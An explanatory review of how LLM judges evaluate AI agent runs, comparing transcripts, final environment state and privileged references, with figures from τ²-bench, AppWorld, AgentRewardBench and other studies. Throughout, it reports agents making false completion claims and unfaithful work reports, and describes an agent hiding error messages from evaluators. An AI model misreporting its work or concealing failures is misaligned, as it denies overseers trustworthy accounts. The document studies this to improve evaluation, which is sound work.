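# What evidence judges of AI agents see: transcripts, final environment state and privileged references

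## What a judge of an agent's run can see

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by acting in software. It calls tools, runs code, or clicks and types in a graphical interface, reads what comes back and picks its next action. The software it acts on is its environment: a website, a phone, a desktop computer, a shop's order database. One attempt at one task is a run, and the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in it is a trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, write the trajectory of a web agent as

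o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

where each o is an observation of the browser (a screenshot and structured text versions of the page), each a is an action and each r is the agent's reasoning for it. When the agent stops, it leaves a final state behind: the last screen, the files, the database records, the settings.

Someone then has to decide whether the agent did the task. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents) come with an official checker, a program that tests the outcome by fixed rules, such as whether a given order now exists in the shop's database. An expert has to write these rules for each task, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives this work as the reason benchmarks for phone agents increasingly use language models as graders. Rules also reject successes that their author did not foresee. Lù and colleagues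 imagine a user who asks an agent to make an offer on a Google Pixel phone on a classifieds site. The agent may pick a different listing from the one in the rule and still do what the user asked.

Human reviewers would catch that, but they are slow and expensive and do not always agree. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first turned to formulas that compare a text with a reference text, and then to language models for work too open-ended for formulas. Agents already in service often have no checker. Their operators mostly monitor them by asking a language model whether the run succeeded, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

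A judge is a language model that receives a task and some record of an agent's run, and returns a verdict of success or failure. Those verdicts are used to rank agents, select training examples and provide rewards in reinforcement learning, where the judge's mistakes affect what the agent learns. You et al. define the judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being evaluated, C is the context supplied with it and ŷ is the verdict. A file or database record that appears in neither x nor C cannot affect the verdict.

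### Three kinds of evidence

A transcript is the recorded text of a trajectory. It contains the messages, the actions and, where the system keeps them, the tools' replies. It shows what the agent attempted and said, which can differ from what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

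Some parts of a transcript deserve more trust than others. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, sorts evidence into two classes. Asserted evidence records the agent's intentions and claims, including its completion message. Attested evidence records the state of the task itself, such as a file read or a screenshot taken after the action. The system can use asserted evidence to decide where to look next, but not to establish on its own that the agent met a requirement. By that standard, a transcript that includes the tools' replies is worth far more than one with only the conversation, though both are called transcripts.

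The final state shows what persisted. An action log records that the agent attempted an edit, and reading the file shows whether the edit reached the disk. The last screen can mislead a judge because a document may display text that the agent never saved. But if the final state contains a $200 refund record, the judge can't tell who created it without also seeing the database as it stood before the run. The judge also can't tell from the record whether $200 was the right amount.

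To decide whether a run succeeded, the judge needs to know what result was wanted. A privileged reference is information that the judge gets and the agent does not: a reference solution, a target database, hidden tests, or a hidden rubric (a list of separate criteria for grading the run). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, uses a privileged reference. The agent can read the company's policy and call its tools, but it cannot read the annotation that lists the correct changes to the database. After the conversation, a program compares the actual database with the one those changes would produce.

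A judge that relies on a reference may reject a good solution that the reference's author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on one flight-booking task of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The run failed the evaluation as written, although the solution was better for the customer.

### The limit that evidence sets

A judge receives e = E(run), where E is the procedure that turns a run into the judge's input. Here, a run includes its task, so the instruction and any reference count as part of e. E varies widely in practice. Lù and colleagues mention inputs ranging from a bare list of actions to the output of another language model that has processed the observations.

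If two runs produce the same e, they get the same verdict. Mahran (2026) proves this as a lemma in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, with the one-line proof that an evaluator computes the same result from the same input. A judge that samples its answers at random may give different verdicts when asked twice, but the sampling causes the difference, not the runs.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) had earlier modeled the same situation for human evaluators, who see observations of an environment but not its underlying states. In its example, an agent installs software from the command line and can redirect error messages so that they never appear. A log without errors is then equally consistent with an agent that left the system untouched and one that hid the error from a failed installation. So the agent can have some influence on what E lets through.

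The limit on accuracy follows quickly. Suppose that of all runs with evidence e, a share p succeeded. A judge that accepts them all is right on a share p of them, and a judge that rejects them all is right on 1 − p. If it accepts a random fraction q, it is right on

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

on average, which lies between those two values. No judge can therefore be right on more than max(p, 1 − p) of these runs. With p = 0.5 the evidence is worth a coin toss, and with p = 0 or p = 1 it settles the matter. For a whole test set the ceiling is the average of these values, weighted by how many runs show each e. A stronger model or a vote among several judges leaves the ceiling where it is. Changing E can raise it.

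The sensible reading of p is the probability of success given e. The argument then doesn't depend on transcripts matching word for word, which real ones hardly ever do. Two refund conversations may differ in every sentence and still be the same evidence, if none of the differences bears on whether the refund went through. On this reading, p also depends on the population of runs. If an agent makes fewer false announcements, its closing message has a higher p, and the same judge does better on that agent's runs without having improved.

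### A constructed example: 100 refunds

The numbers in this example are invented. In each of 100 runs, a customer asks for a refund, and the company's policy sets the correct amount. The agent ends 90 of the runs by saying that it issued the refund. The database contains a refund in 60 of those 90 runs and in none of the other 10, and the amount is correct in 48 of the 60. Those 48 runs are successes and the other 52 are failures.

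So in 30 runs, the agent announces a refund that does not exist. This is a false completion claim, meaning the agent says a task is done when it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) documents real examples from airline and retail agents.

The first example is a judge that reads only the closing message and accepts every run that announces a refund. Three measures describe this judge, all treating a successful run as the "positive" case, as Wang and colleagues do.

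- Precision is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded: 48 of 90, or 53%.
- Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts: 48 of 48, or 100%.
- The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts: 42 of 52, or 81%.

All 42 are cases of false credit, meaning the judge marked a failed run as a success. The opposite error, false rejection, does not occur here.

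No judge with the same evidence could be more accurate than this one, even though it looks gullible. Among the 90 runs that announce a refund, p is 48/90, so the ceiling is 53%. Among the other 10, p is 0 and the ceiling is 100%. The most verdicts any judge could expect to get right across all 100 runs is therefore 58, which is what this judge achieves. A judge that distrusted every message and rejected all 100 runs would be right 52 times, but it might still be the better choice where false credit does more damage than false rejection, since both errors count equally toward the ceiling.

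A judge that can read the database but doesn't know the policy accepts all 60 runs with a refund on record. Its precision is 80% and its false positive rate is 23% (12 of 52), because 12 of the refunds are for the wrong amount and the judge has nothing to compare them with. This assumes that the wrong amounts don't look odd in themselves, as a million-dollar refund would. If the judge is also given the required amount for each case, it makes no errors.

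The policy text helps a judge less than a reference that states the required amount. The airline policy in Yao and colleagues' paper allows $100 per passenger for a canceled flight and $50 for a delayed one, and only to customers with a certain membership, cabin class or insurance. A judge with only the text has to find the relevant facts about the customer and flight and apply the rule correctly to get the amount, which the reference already gives.

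Two further measures correct for chance. Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give, as a share of the most that could be achieved beyond chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The message-reading judge agrees with the truth on 58% of runs. A rater that accepted 90% of runs at random would agree with the truth on 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.52 = 48.4%. Kappa is therefore 0.096/0.516, or 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

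AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a judge's scores separate two kinds of case. It is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC also works for yes-or-no verdicts, which are scores with two values.

| What the judge has | Runs accepted | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Kappa | AUROC |
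|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing message | 90 | 53% | 100% | 81% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Database | 60 | 80% | 100% | 23% | 88% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Database and required amount | 48 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Kappa and AUROC matter most when nearly all runs have the same outcome. In an experiment in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters read 660 transcripts, 64 of them successes, and scored each from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating failure. It gave 100 to 640 runs, including every success, and 0 to the other 20. If 100 counts as a verdict of failure and 0 as a verdict of success, the model judged 576 runs correctly, an accuracy of 87%. Calling every run a failure would have been correct for 596. The model's AUROC is 0.483, and its kappa works out to slightly below zero.

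### What the database cannot show

In the refund example, the database and the required amount were enough to judge the run, because success meant only that the right refund existed. Companies usually want more than a correct result. The retail policy in Yao and colleagues requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start by looking up their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code, even if the customer has already given the ID. The lookup doesn't change the database, so the final records can be identical whether or not the agent did it. A transcript that includes the tool calls shows whether it did.

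Suppose the agent skipped this check in 8 of the 48 correct refunds, and the company counts those runs as failures. The judge that previously made no errors sees the same evidence in all 48 runs, but only 40 now count as successes, so it can judge at most 83% of them correctly, even with more detail about the refund record.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides the environment's state into two kinds. Databases and payment records persist, but session state, such as whether the customer has authenticated, is ephemeral, so a comparison of final databases misses it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in their own benchmark a matching database may be necessary for success but not sufficient, since the agent might have issued a return without asking the customer to confirm. A grading plan for refunds in Anthropic's guide checks the stored state for a processed refund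 and the tool calls for an identity verification and an amount of at most $100. Requirements on what the run achieved are called outcome criteria, and requirements on how the agent acted are called process criteria.

Runs that pass on outcome but fail on process are common, at least by a strict count. Cao and colleagues found that, in τ-bench runs by three models, 27 to 78% of the reported successes contained a violation. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect τ²-bench reward contained at least one violation. Neither figure is a rate of serious misconduct. A frequent violation in *Willful Disobedience* was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which the rules forbid but which need not change the result. Cao and colleagues used a language model to find violations, so their count includes that model's errors.

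### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A judge can err because the decisive fact was missing from its input, or because it misread that fact when it was there. The ceiling max(p, 1 − p) explains only the errors caused by missing evidence.

Lù and colleagues give examples of both. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this item was in the requested position. A judge without the screenshots could rely only on that reasoning. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, and the agent stopped after adding it to the cart. The agent reported that it had found the cereal and never claimed to have paid, but the judge still wrote that it had bought the cereal.

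A single wrong verdict often does not reveal which kind of error produced it. An experiment can, by holding the run and the judge fixed and changing only the evidence. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, did this with runs from four benchmarks and seven judge models. They began with verdicts that were correct on the full record, which shows that the judge could handle the evidence when it had it. Then they hid part of the record in one of three ways:

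- One high-level action stood in for several detailed ones, and 31.0% of the correct verdicts failed.
- Part of the work went to a second agent whose steps the judge could not read, and 30.9% failed.
- A marker replaced the earlier history of the run, and 20.3% failed.

Restoring the hidden evidence recovered 85.5% of the failures. Not all of this recovery is due to the evidence, because asking the judge again without restoring anything also recovered some verdicts. However, restoring exactly what was hidden recovered more than restoring part of it, and restoring part of it recovered more than only asking again.

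"Failed" here means that the judge gave either a wrong verdict or no usable verdict, and its instructions affected which was more common. Judges that answered directly tended to be wrong, while those that first had to list their evidence and assess whether it sufficed more often declined to answer. Declining is a reasonable response to missing evidence, and Sun and colleagues include it in their system as a third verdict beside success and failure. In the refund example, a judge that abstained on all 90 announcements would give no false credit but would also find none of the 48 successes.

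To find errors that come from misreading evidence, an experimenter can give a judge the evidence and see which errors remain. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) planted faults in recorded runs and gave two existing judges the complete record. Both still did worse than a system that checks each claim against its source before using it. The judges in Advani's experiments remained poor at spotting false completion claims even when given the full task specification.

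The near-constant Mistral judge is harder to classify. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points to missing evidence, because success on τ-bench depends on the final database, some tasks require no change to it, and a successful run can end in the same hand-off as a failed one. That explanation is incomplete if the transcript includes the tool calls. The databases that Yao and colleagues built change only through those calls, and each call has a fixed effect, so the calls and the starting data together determine the final state. The transcript still lacks the target state. If a capable judge had the company's policy, it could often work out the target from the policy and the customer's request. The Mistral judge gives the same answer for 97% of runs, so its results are poor evidence on whether this can be done.

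## Transcript only: customer-service and app agents that say they are done

Advani tested transcript judges more broadly, using five judge models and six combinations of evidence and instructions on runs from τ²-bench. Advani also tested three of the judges on runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps through APIs.

τ²-bench, like its predecessor, compares the final state with a hidden target, and AppWorld tests the changes the agent made to the apps' databases. Because neither benchmark relies on the agent's word to decide whether a run succeeded, Advani could compare what agents said they had done with what they had actually done.

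### Sorting the failures

The 9,876 τ²-bench runs come from the benchmark's public leaderboard and cover eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each run, the agent serves a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

Advani sorted the failed runs by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of text patterns. One list matches announcements of completed work, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set". The other matches admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. Advani counted runs that matched only the first list as false completion claims (616 runs), those that matched only the second as honest failures (753), and those that matched both or neither as ambiguous (361). Human reviewers classified the closing behavior of 200 runs from the first two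 groups and agreed with the patterns on 91.5%.

This procedure checks what the agent said and whether the run failed, but not whether the announced action took place. The 616 therefore also include any agent that refunds the wrong amount and accurately reports doing so. In the refund example, the procedure would count the 12 wrong refunds along with the 30 that did not exist.

This is probably not rare in τ²-bench, but it is unclear how often it happens. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as agents on the airline and retail tasks, and two annotators labeled 120 of the runs. They judged the agent's decision about changing the database to be wrong in 53 runs. The agent failed to make a required change in 13 of these, made a forbidden change in 11, and made a required change with the wrong content or at the wrong time in another 25. Im chose the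 120 runs partly by how automatic evaluators disagreed about them, so the counts are not rates for the whole benchmark.

For AppWorld, Advani could read each agent's claim directly from a status field, where the agent writes "success" or "fail" when it finishes. The agents are built on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Two of the four agent designs write "success" whenever they finish, so Advani left them out, along with runs that ended without a status. The remaining 1,879 runs are all failures, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them.

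### How common false completion claims are

| Runs | Failures | False completion claim | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| τ²-bench retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld subset | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | – |

Advani also gives the retail figure as 48%. The AppWorld figure is higher partly because it excludes another 1,042 runs, from the same two agent designs, that stopped without a status. If all of those runs count as failures, the share with a false completion claim drops to 49%, close to the airline and retail figures.

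The share of failures involving false completion claims varied widely by model on τ²-bench. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Long reasoning did not prevent these claims in the Qwen model, which tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

Telecom differs from the other domains in its low rate of false completion claims. There the simulated customer can also act on the system and see its state, and Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims. This is only a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such domain and contributes just 15 false completion claims. Only 18% of telecom failures match neither list of patterns and count as ambiguous. That share should be more than half if the rate were low because the patterns, several of which mention refunds, orders and reservations, miss the way troubleshooting sessions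 end. The mix of models is harder to rule out. If most telecom failures came from models that readily admit failure, the rate would be low whatever the customer could do. The agent may also learn about more of its failures in telecom, because a customer whose phone still doesn't work can say so before the conversation ends, while an airline customer may have no way to notice that a refund is missing.

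Agents built on 2026 models still make false completion claims. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. The agent ends an attempt by calling a function that records whether it claims success, and a hidden program checks the physical outcome. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2% with one harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and in 26.8% with another. These rates include failed attempts that hit a limit on calls or time before the agent gave a verdict. Among failed attempts with a verdict, GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 18% and Opus 5 in 48% with either harness.

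*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also used simulated robots and ran GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex software, but its results were very different, with 70.9% of the model's failed runs ending in a completion claim. The two studies use different tasks and end runs differently. Lyu and colleagues' agents have to fill in a success flag, whereas Bai and colleagues' agents choose between declaring completion and giving up. An agent may admit failure more readily when it has to state directly whether it succeeded, though neither study tests this.

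The rate of false success announcements also depends on whether it is calculated over all success announcements or over failed runs. *CURA* (2026), which develops alarms for agents that operate computers, compares two agents on 361 tasks. When the stronger agent, Qwen3.7-plus, announced success, it was right 80.7% of the time, against 44.9% for the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. But the stronger agent never declared a failure, and its counts imply that it falsely announced success in 64 of its 71 failed runs (90%), against 118 of 248 (48%) for the weaker one. The last column of the next table, some of which follows from published counts, shows how far an operator can trust an announcement.

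| Agent | Failed runs with a false claim | Success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld subset (Advani) | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra, robot programs (Lyu and colleagues) | 15% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5, two harnesses (Lyu and colleagues) | 34% and 27% | 27% and 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, robot tasks (Bai and colleagues) | 71% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, robot tasks (Bai and colleagues) | 82% | 26% |
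| Qwen3.7-plus, computer use (*CURA*) | 90% | 19% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, computer use (*CURA*) | 48% | 55% |

A transcript is enough to expose some false claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and used the tool record to determine which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a complete review. A judge with the tool record can catch every such claim. A judge can also catch any claim of action by an assistant that has no tools. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), 8.7% of replies from such assistants claimed an action that never happened.

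Other false claims look true even in a complete transcript. In a task from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. The request, the response and the model's claim all agree, so a judge would have to check the order itself to catch the false claim.

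### Six ways to present a run to a judge

For the judge experiment on τ²-bench, Advani sampled about 300 runs, split roughly evenly among false completion claims, successes and honest failures. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence in that verdict, and Advani converted these into a failure score. AUROC here measures how reliably false completion claims get higher failure scores than successes.

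The conditions were as follows:

- **Full transcript:** the judge reads all messages, tool calls and tool results.
- **No closing message:** the transcript stops before the agent's last message.
- **Checklist:** the judge reads the full transcript and first checks five points, such as whether the agent made all required tool calls and whether any returned an error.
- **Tools only:** the judge sees the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, but nothing the agent wrote to the user.
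- **Stepwise:** the judge goes through the full transcript turn by turn before giving its verdict.
- **Specification:** the judge reads the full transcript together with the user's scenario, the list of expected actions and the evaluation criteria.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
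| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Tools only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Stepwise | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No combination scores above 0.65, and many are close to chance. Each figure comes from about 200 runs, so the sampling error is roughly ±0.08, and most differences between conditions are too small to interpret.

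Advani concludes that "judges do not lack information, they fail to use it", because Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.640 without the specification to 0.632 with it. But the 0.640 also comes from transcripts without the closing message, while the 0.632 comes from transcripts that include it. On the same full transcript, adding the specification raised Sonnet from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o from 0.488 to 0.529, and left Llama unchanged. These gains could be noise, and they are small for judges that could compare the list of expected actions with the calls in the transcript. So the conclusion seems fair for these three judges in this one condition.

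It does not carry over to the other five conditions, in which the judges were not told the correct result. The checklist has the judge check whether the agent made all required tool calls, but does not list them. A judge can see from the transcript that a refund call is missing, but often cannot see that the amount is wrong, as in the refund example. Advani's labels mix the two cases, so we cannot tell from the AUROC figures how many errors come from each.

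The way the test groups were built also puts the judges at a disadvantage. By definition, every false completion claim ends in confident wording, while the successes can end in any way. Im points out that in many τ²-bench tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request. A judge that doesn't know the policy may well answer "no" when asked whether an agent that correctly refused had completed the user's task. That raises the failure scores of real successes and lowers the AUROC.

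Truncated evidence might be another problem. Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters when preparing runs for the text classifiers described below, but doesn't say whether the judges read the same shortened text. In Im's runs, tool results averaged 663 characters in airline tasks and 976 in retail tasks. In one of Im's experiments, a model that had to approve database changes received only the first 800 characters of each message. It rejected a valid order change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950. Still, when Im gave GPT-4.1 mini complete transcripts to judge, its verdicts hardly improved, so truncation is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

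The AppWorld experiment is weaker evidence about judges than its figures suggest, because all 200 test runs were failures. The agent had claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half, and AUROC measures how well the judge's scores separate these halves. A perfect judge would call every run a failure with full confidence, which would give it an AUROC of 0.5. The judges in the experiment saw only a list of API calls, such as a request to read the Amazon cart, without what the calls returned. GPT-4o's best AUROC was 0.537. Sonnet's fell from 0.368 to 0.289 when the judge also received the task, and to 0.274 with a reminder that reading data cannot change it.

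### Confident wording

To explain the low scores on τ²-bench, Advani compared false completion claims with honest failures. Both groups failed, so a judge that correctly identified the outcome would score them similarly, for an AUROC near 0.5. The actual AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 for all five judges in every condition except the specification, which this comparison leaves out. In at least 70% of pairs, the judge rated failure as more likely when the agent had admitted it. Advani takes this as a sign that confident wording sways judges.

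Wording probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the range of 0.18 to 0.30 includes the tools-only condition, which leaves out the agent's messages. An agent that gives up leaves other traces, such as a call that transfers the customer to a human. A judge that isn't given the target also has good reason to be more confident about a run in which the agent gave up than about one in which a refund call went through. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if the judge interpreted its evidence perfectly.

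In a smaller experiment, Advani tested the effect of wording alone by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident announcements of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). These errors came from how the judges read the transcript, since only the agent's last message had changed.

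### Classifiers that count words

Advani also trained simple text classifiers to separate false completion claims from successes. These classifiers use the words and word pairs in a transcript, giving less weight to those that occur in most transcripts. On τ²-bench tasks not in the training data, one reached an AUROC of 0.83, well above any judge's. A neural model with 184 million parameters did no better. On AppWorld, a classifier that used only the sequence of API calls reached 0.95.

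The τ²-bench classifier benefits from the same grouping that hurts the judges. Every false completion claim matches the list of confident phrases and some successes do not, so the classifier can score better by recognizing those phrases. To check for this, Advani removed the 30 most important words and word pairs, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. Another test left out the closing message and still gave 0.924. These scores are far above the 0.83 for unfamiliar tasks and match those from a random split, in which runs of the same task appear in both training and test data, so the classifier may have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

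The classifier also does poorly in a domain it wasn't trained on. It scores between 0.66 and 0.70 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version's score rises to between 0.79 and 0.83. The AppWorld classifier has a different limitation. It separates failed runs in which the agent claims success from failed runs in which the agent admits failure. It scores 0.95 at predicting from the calls what the agent will claim about a failed run, but an operator would still need to know that the run had failed.

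Advani proposes using the τ²-bench classifier to choose runs for human review. If it flags 10% of runs, it finds 72% of the false completion claims, and half of the flagged runs are false alarms. The best judge, flagging the same share, finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the reported recall and precision imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs contained false completion claims, against about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs contain one, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of them. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, but this comparison doesn't support the claim that it finds four to eight times as many cases.

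### Newer judges

The five judges date from 2024 and 2025, so they are old by late-2026 standards. Im tested both an old judge and a newer one. GPT-4.1 mini read the transcripts of 2,160 airline and retail runs, with long tool results and long transcripts cut short, and accepted 92.3% of the runs that the official checker failed. Its precision works out to 55%, barely above the 53% of all runs that passed, so its approval carried almost no information. The official checker also makes mistakes, but the judge's false positive rate was still about 92% when measured against the annotators' labels.

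GPT-5.6 Sol, which read complete transcripts, did much better. On the 120 annotated runs, weighted to represent the full set, it accepted about 30% of the failures and rejected about 23% of the successes. The cuts to GPT-4.1 mini's transcripts explain little of the gap. When both judges read complete transcripts without the policy, GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the annotators on task success in only 60% of runs, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1 mini must have misread or ignored a lot of evidence that a better model could use.

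Giving the judges the policy did not fix the remaining errors. GPT-4.1 mini hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Sol went from accepting 6 of the 11 forbidden database changes to accepting none, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect. Some of these rejections may reflect different standards, since the annotators excused mistakes that the agent had corrected by the end, while a judge given the policy may count each one.

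A program with a very small privileged reference did about as well as the newer judge. Im gave the program only one piece of privileged information, whether a task calls for any change to the database, and had it check whether the agent made one. It agreed with the annotators on task success in 77% of runs, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, a difference well within the margin of error. The program caught all 11 forbidden changes but could not catch the 25 runs in which the agent made an expected change incorrectly.

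When the transcript definitely contains the decisive evidence, the judge's instructions can make a large difference. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave them to a judge with 14 billion parameters. Some faults left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the request and reply had the same input for the faulty run and the original. It flagged both equally often, at 34 to 76% depending on the type of fault. With every step visible, the judge's flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on their originals. When Mohammadi told it to check each step, the difference rose to 100 points.

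*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in real software projects. In one case an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Annotators found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. GPT-6 Astra then compared reports with the record of the work. It found 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When its instructions were based on a list of common kinds of misreporting, those figures rose to 87% and 91%. The test left out claims that the annotators could not settle from the record, so missing evidence should explain few of the remaining errors.

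Telling Advani's older judges to check the transcript step by step, or against a checklist, made little difference. Newer models might also use the list of expected actions better. Neither Advani nor Im gave a 2026 model both that list and the full transcript, which would be the fairest test of whether judges fail to use the evidence they are given.

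## The final screen: web agents in AgentRewardBench

When a web agent stops, it leaves a page open in the browser, and a judge can look at that page as well as the transcript. AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues published in April 2025, lets researchers measure how much seeing the page helps. It has expert labels for a large set of runs, and one experiment gives the same judge the same runs with and without the final page.

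### Runs and labels

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five older benchmarks. WebArena uses self-hosted sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, such as buying the TV with the widest bezel. AssistantBench sends agents onto the live web. WorkArena and its harder successor, WorkArena++, use the office software ServiceNow. The agents were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL.

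Six experts labeled the runs using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. When the screenshots weren't enough, they could open the environment or read the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the page. They recorded whether the agent reached the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions in a loop. A second annotator labeled only GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the first about success on 89.3% of them. Since about 42% of those runs were successes, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.78.

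The judges' scores come from a test set of 1,106 runs. The published percentages imply that 295 of these runs succeeded and 811 failed. The counts below also come from those percentages.

### What each judge received

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the oldest of the judging methods in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*. They gave GPT-4V the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot. In a second version, one model captioned the screenshot and a text-only model judged from the caption. Adding earlier screenshots had not improved the verdicts in preliminary tests, probably because models of the time handled long inputs badly, so they used only the last one.

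GPT-4V agreed with WebArena's official checker on 80.6% of runs, and GPT-4 with captions on 82.1%. But the agent passed only about 15.6% of the tasks, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the checker on about 84%. The verdicts were still useful, because an agent that retried whenever the judge reported failure raised its success rate by up to 29% in relative terms.

Lù and colleagues reran this method with GPT-4o, giving it the agent's thoughts and actions. They also tested NNetNav, in which one model summarizes how the page changed at each step and another uses the summaries to rate the run from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or more counts as success. Their own simplified judge receives the agent's reasoning and actions, plus either the last accessibility tree or the last screenshot.

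| Judge | View of the pages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' method, GPT-4o | Last screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Same method, GPT-4o | Caption of last screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 70B | Summaries of changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Simplified, Llama 3.3 70B | Last tree | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| Simplified, GPT-4o | Last tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Simplified, GPT-4o | Last screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% |
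| Simplified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Last tree | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Simplified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Last screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Simplified, Qwen2.5-VL | Last tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Simplified, Qwen2.5-VL | Last screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. NNetNav, the only method compared here whose input covers the pages of the whole run, had the lowest precision. The same Llama model did much better with only the final accessibility tree and the agent's own account. NNetNav's rating scale may explain some of the difference, but its summaries can also omit the detail that shows whether a run succeeded.

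These are 2025 results, and later models are better judges. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), o4-mini graded the same runs from several selected screenshots and reached 82.0% precision, but it found only 47.8% of the successes. Part of the gain comes from the extra screenshots, since the GPT-4o version Lù and colleagues used reached 73.7% precision with them.

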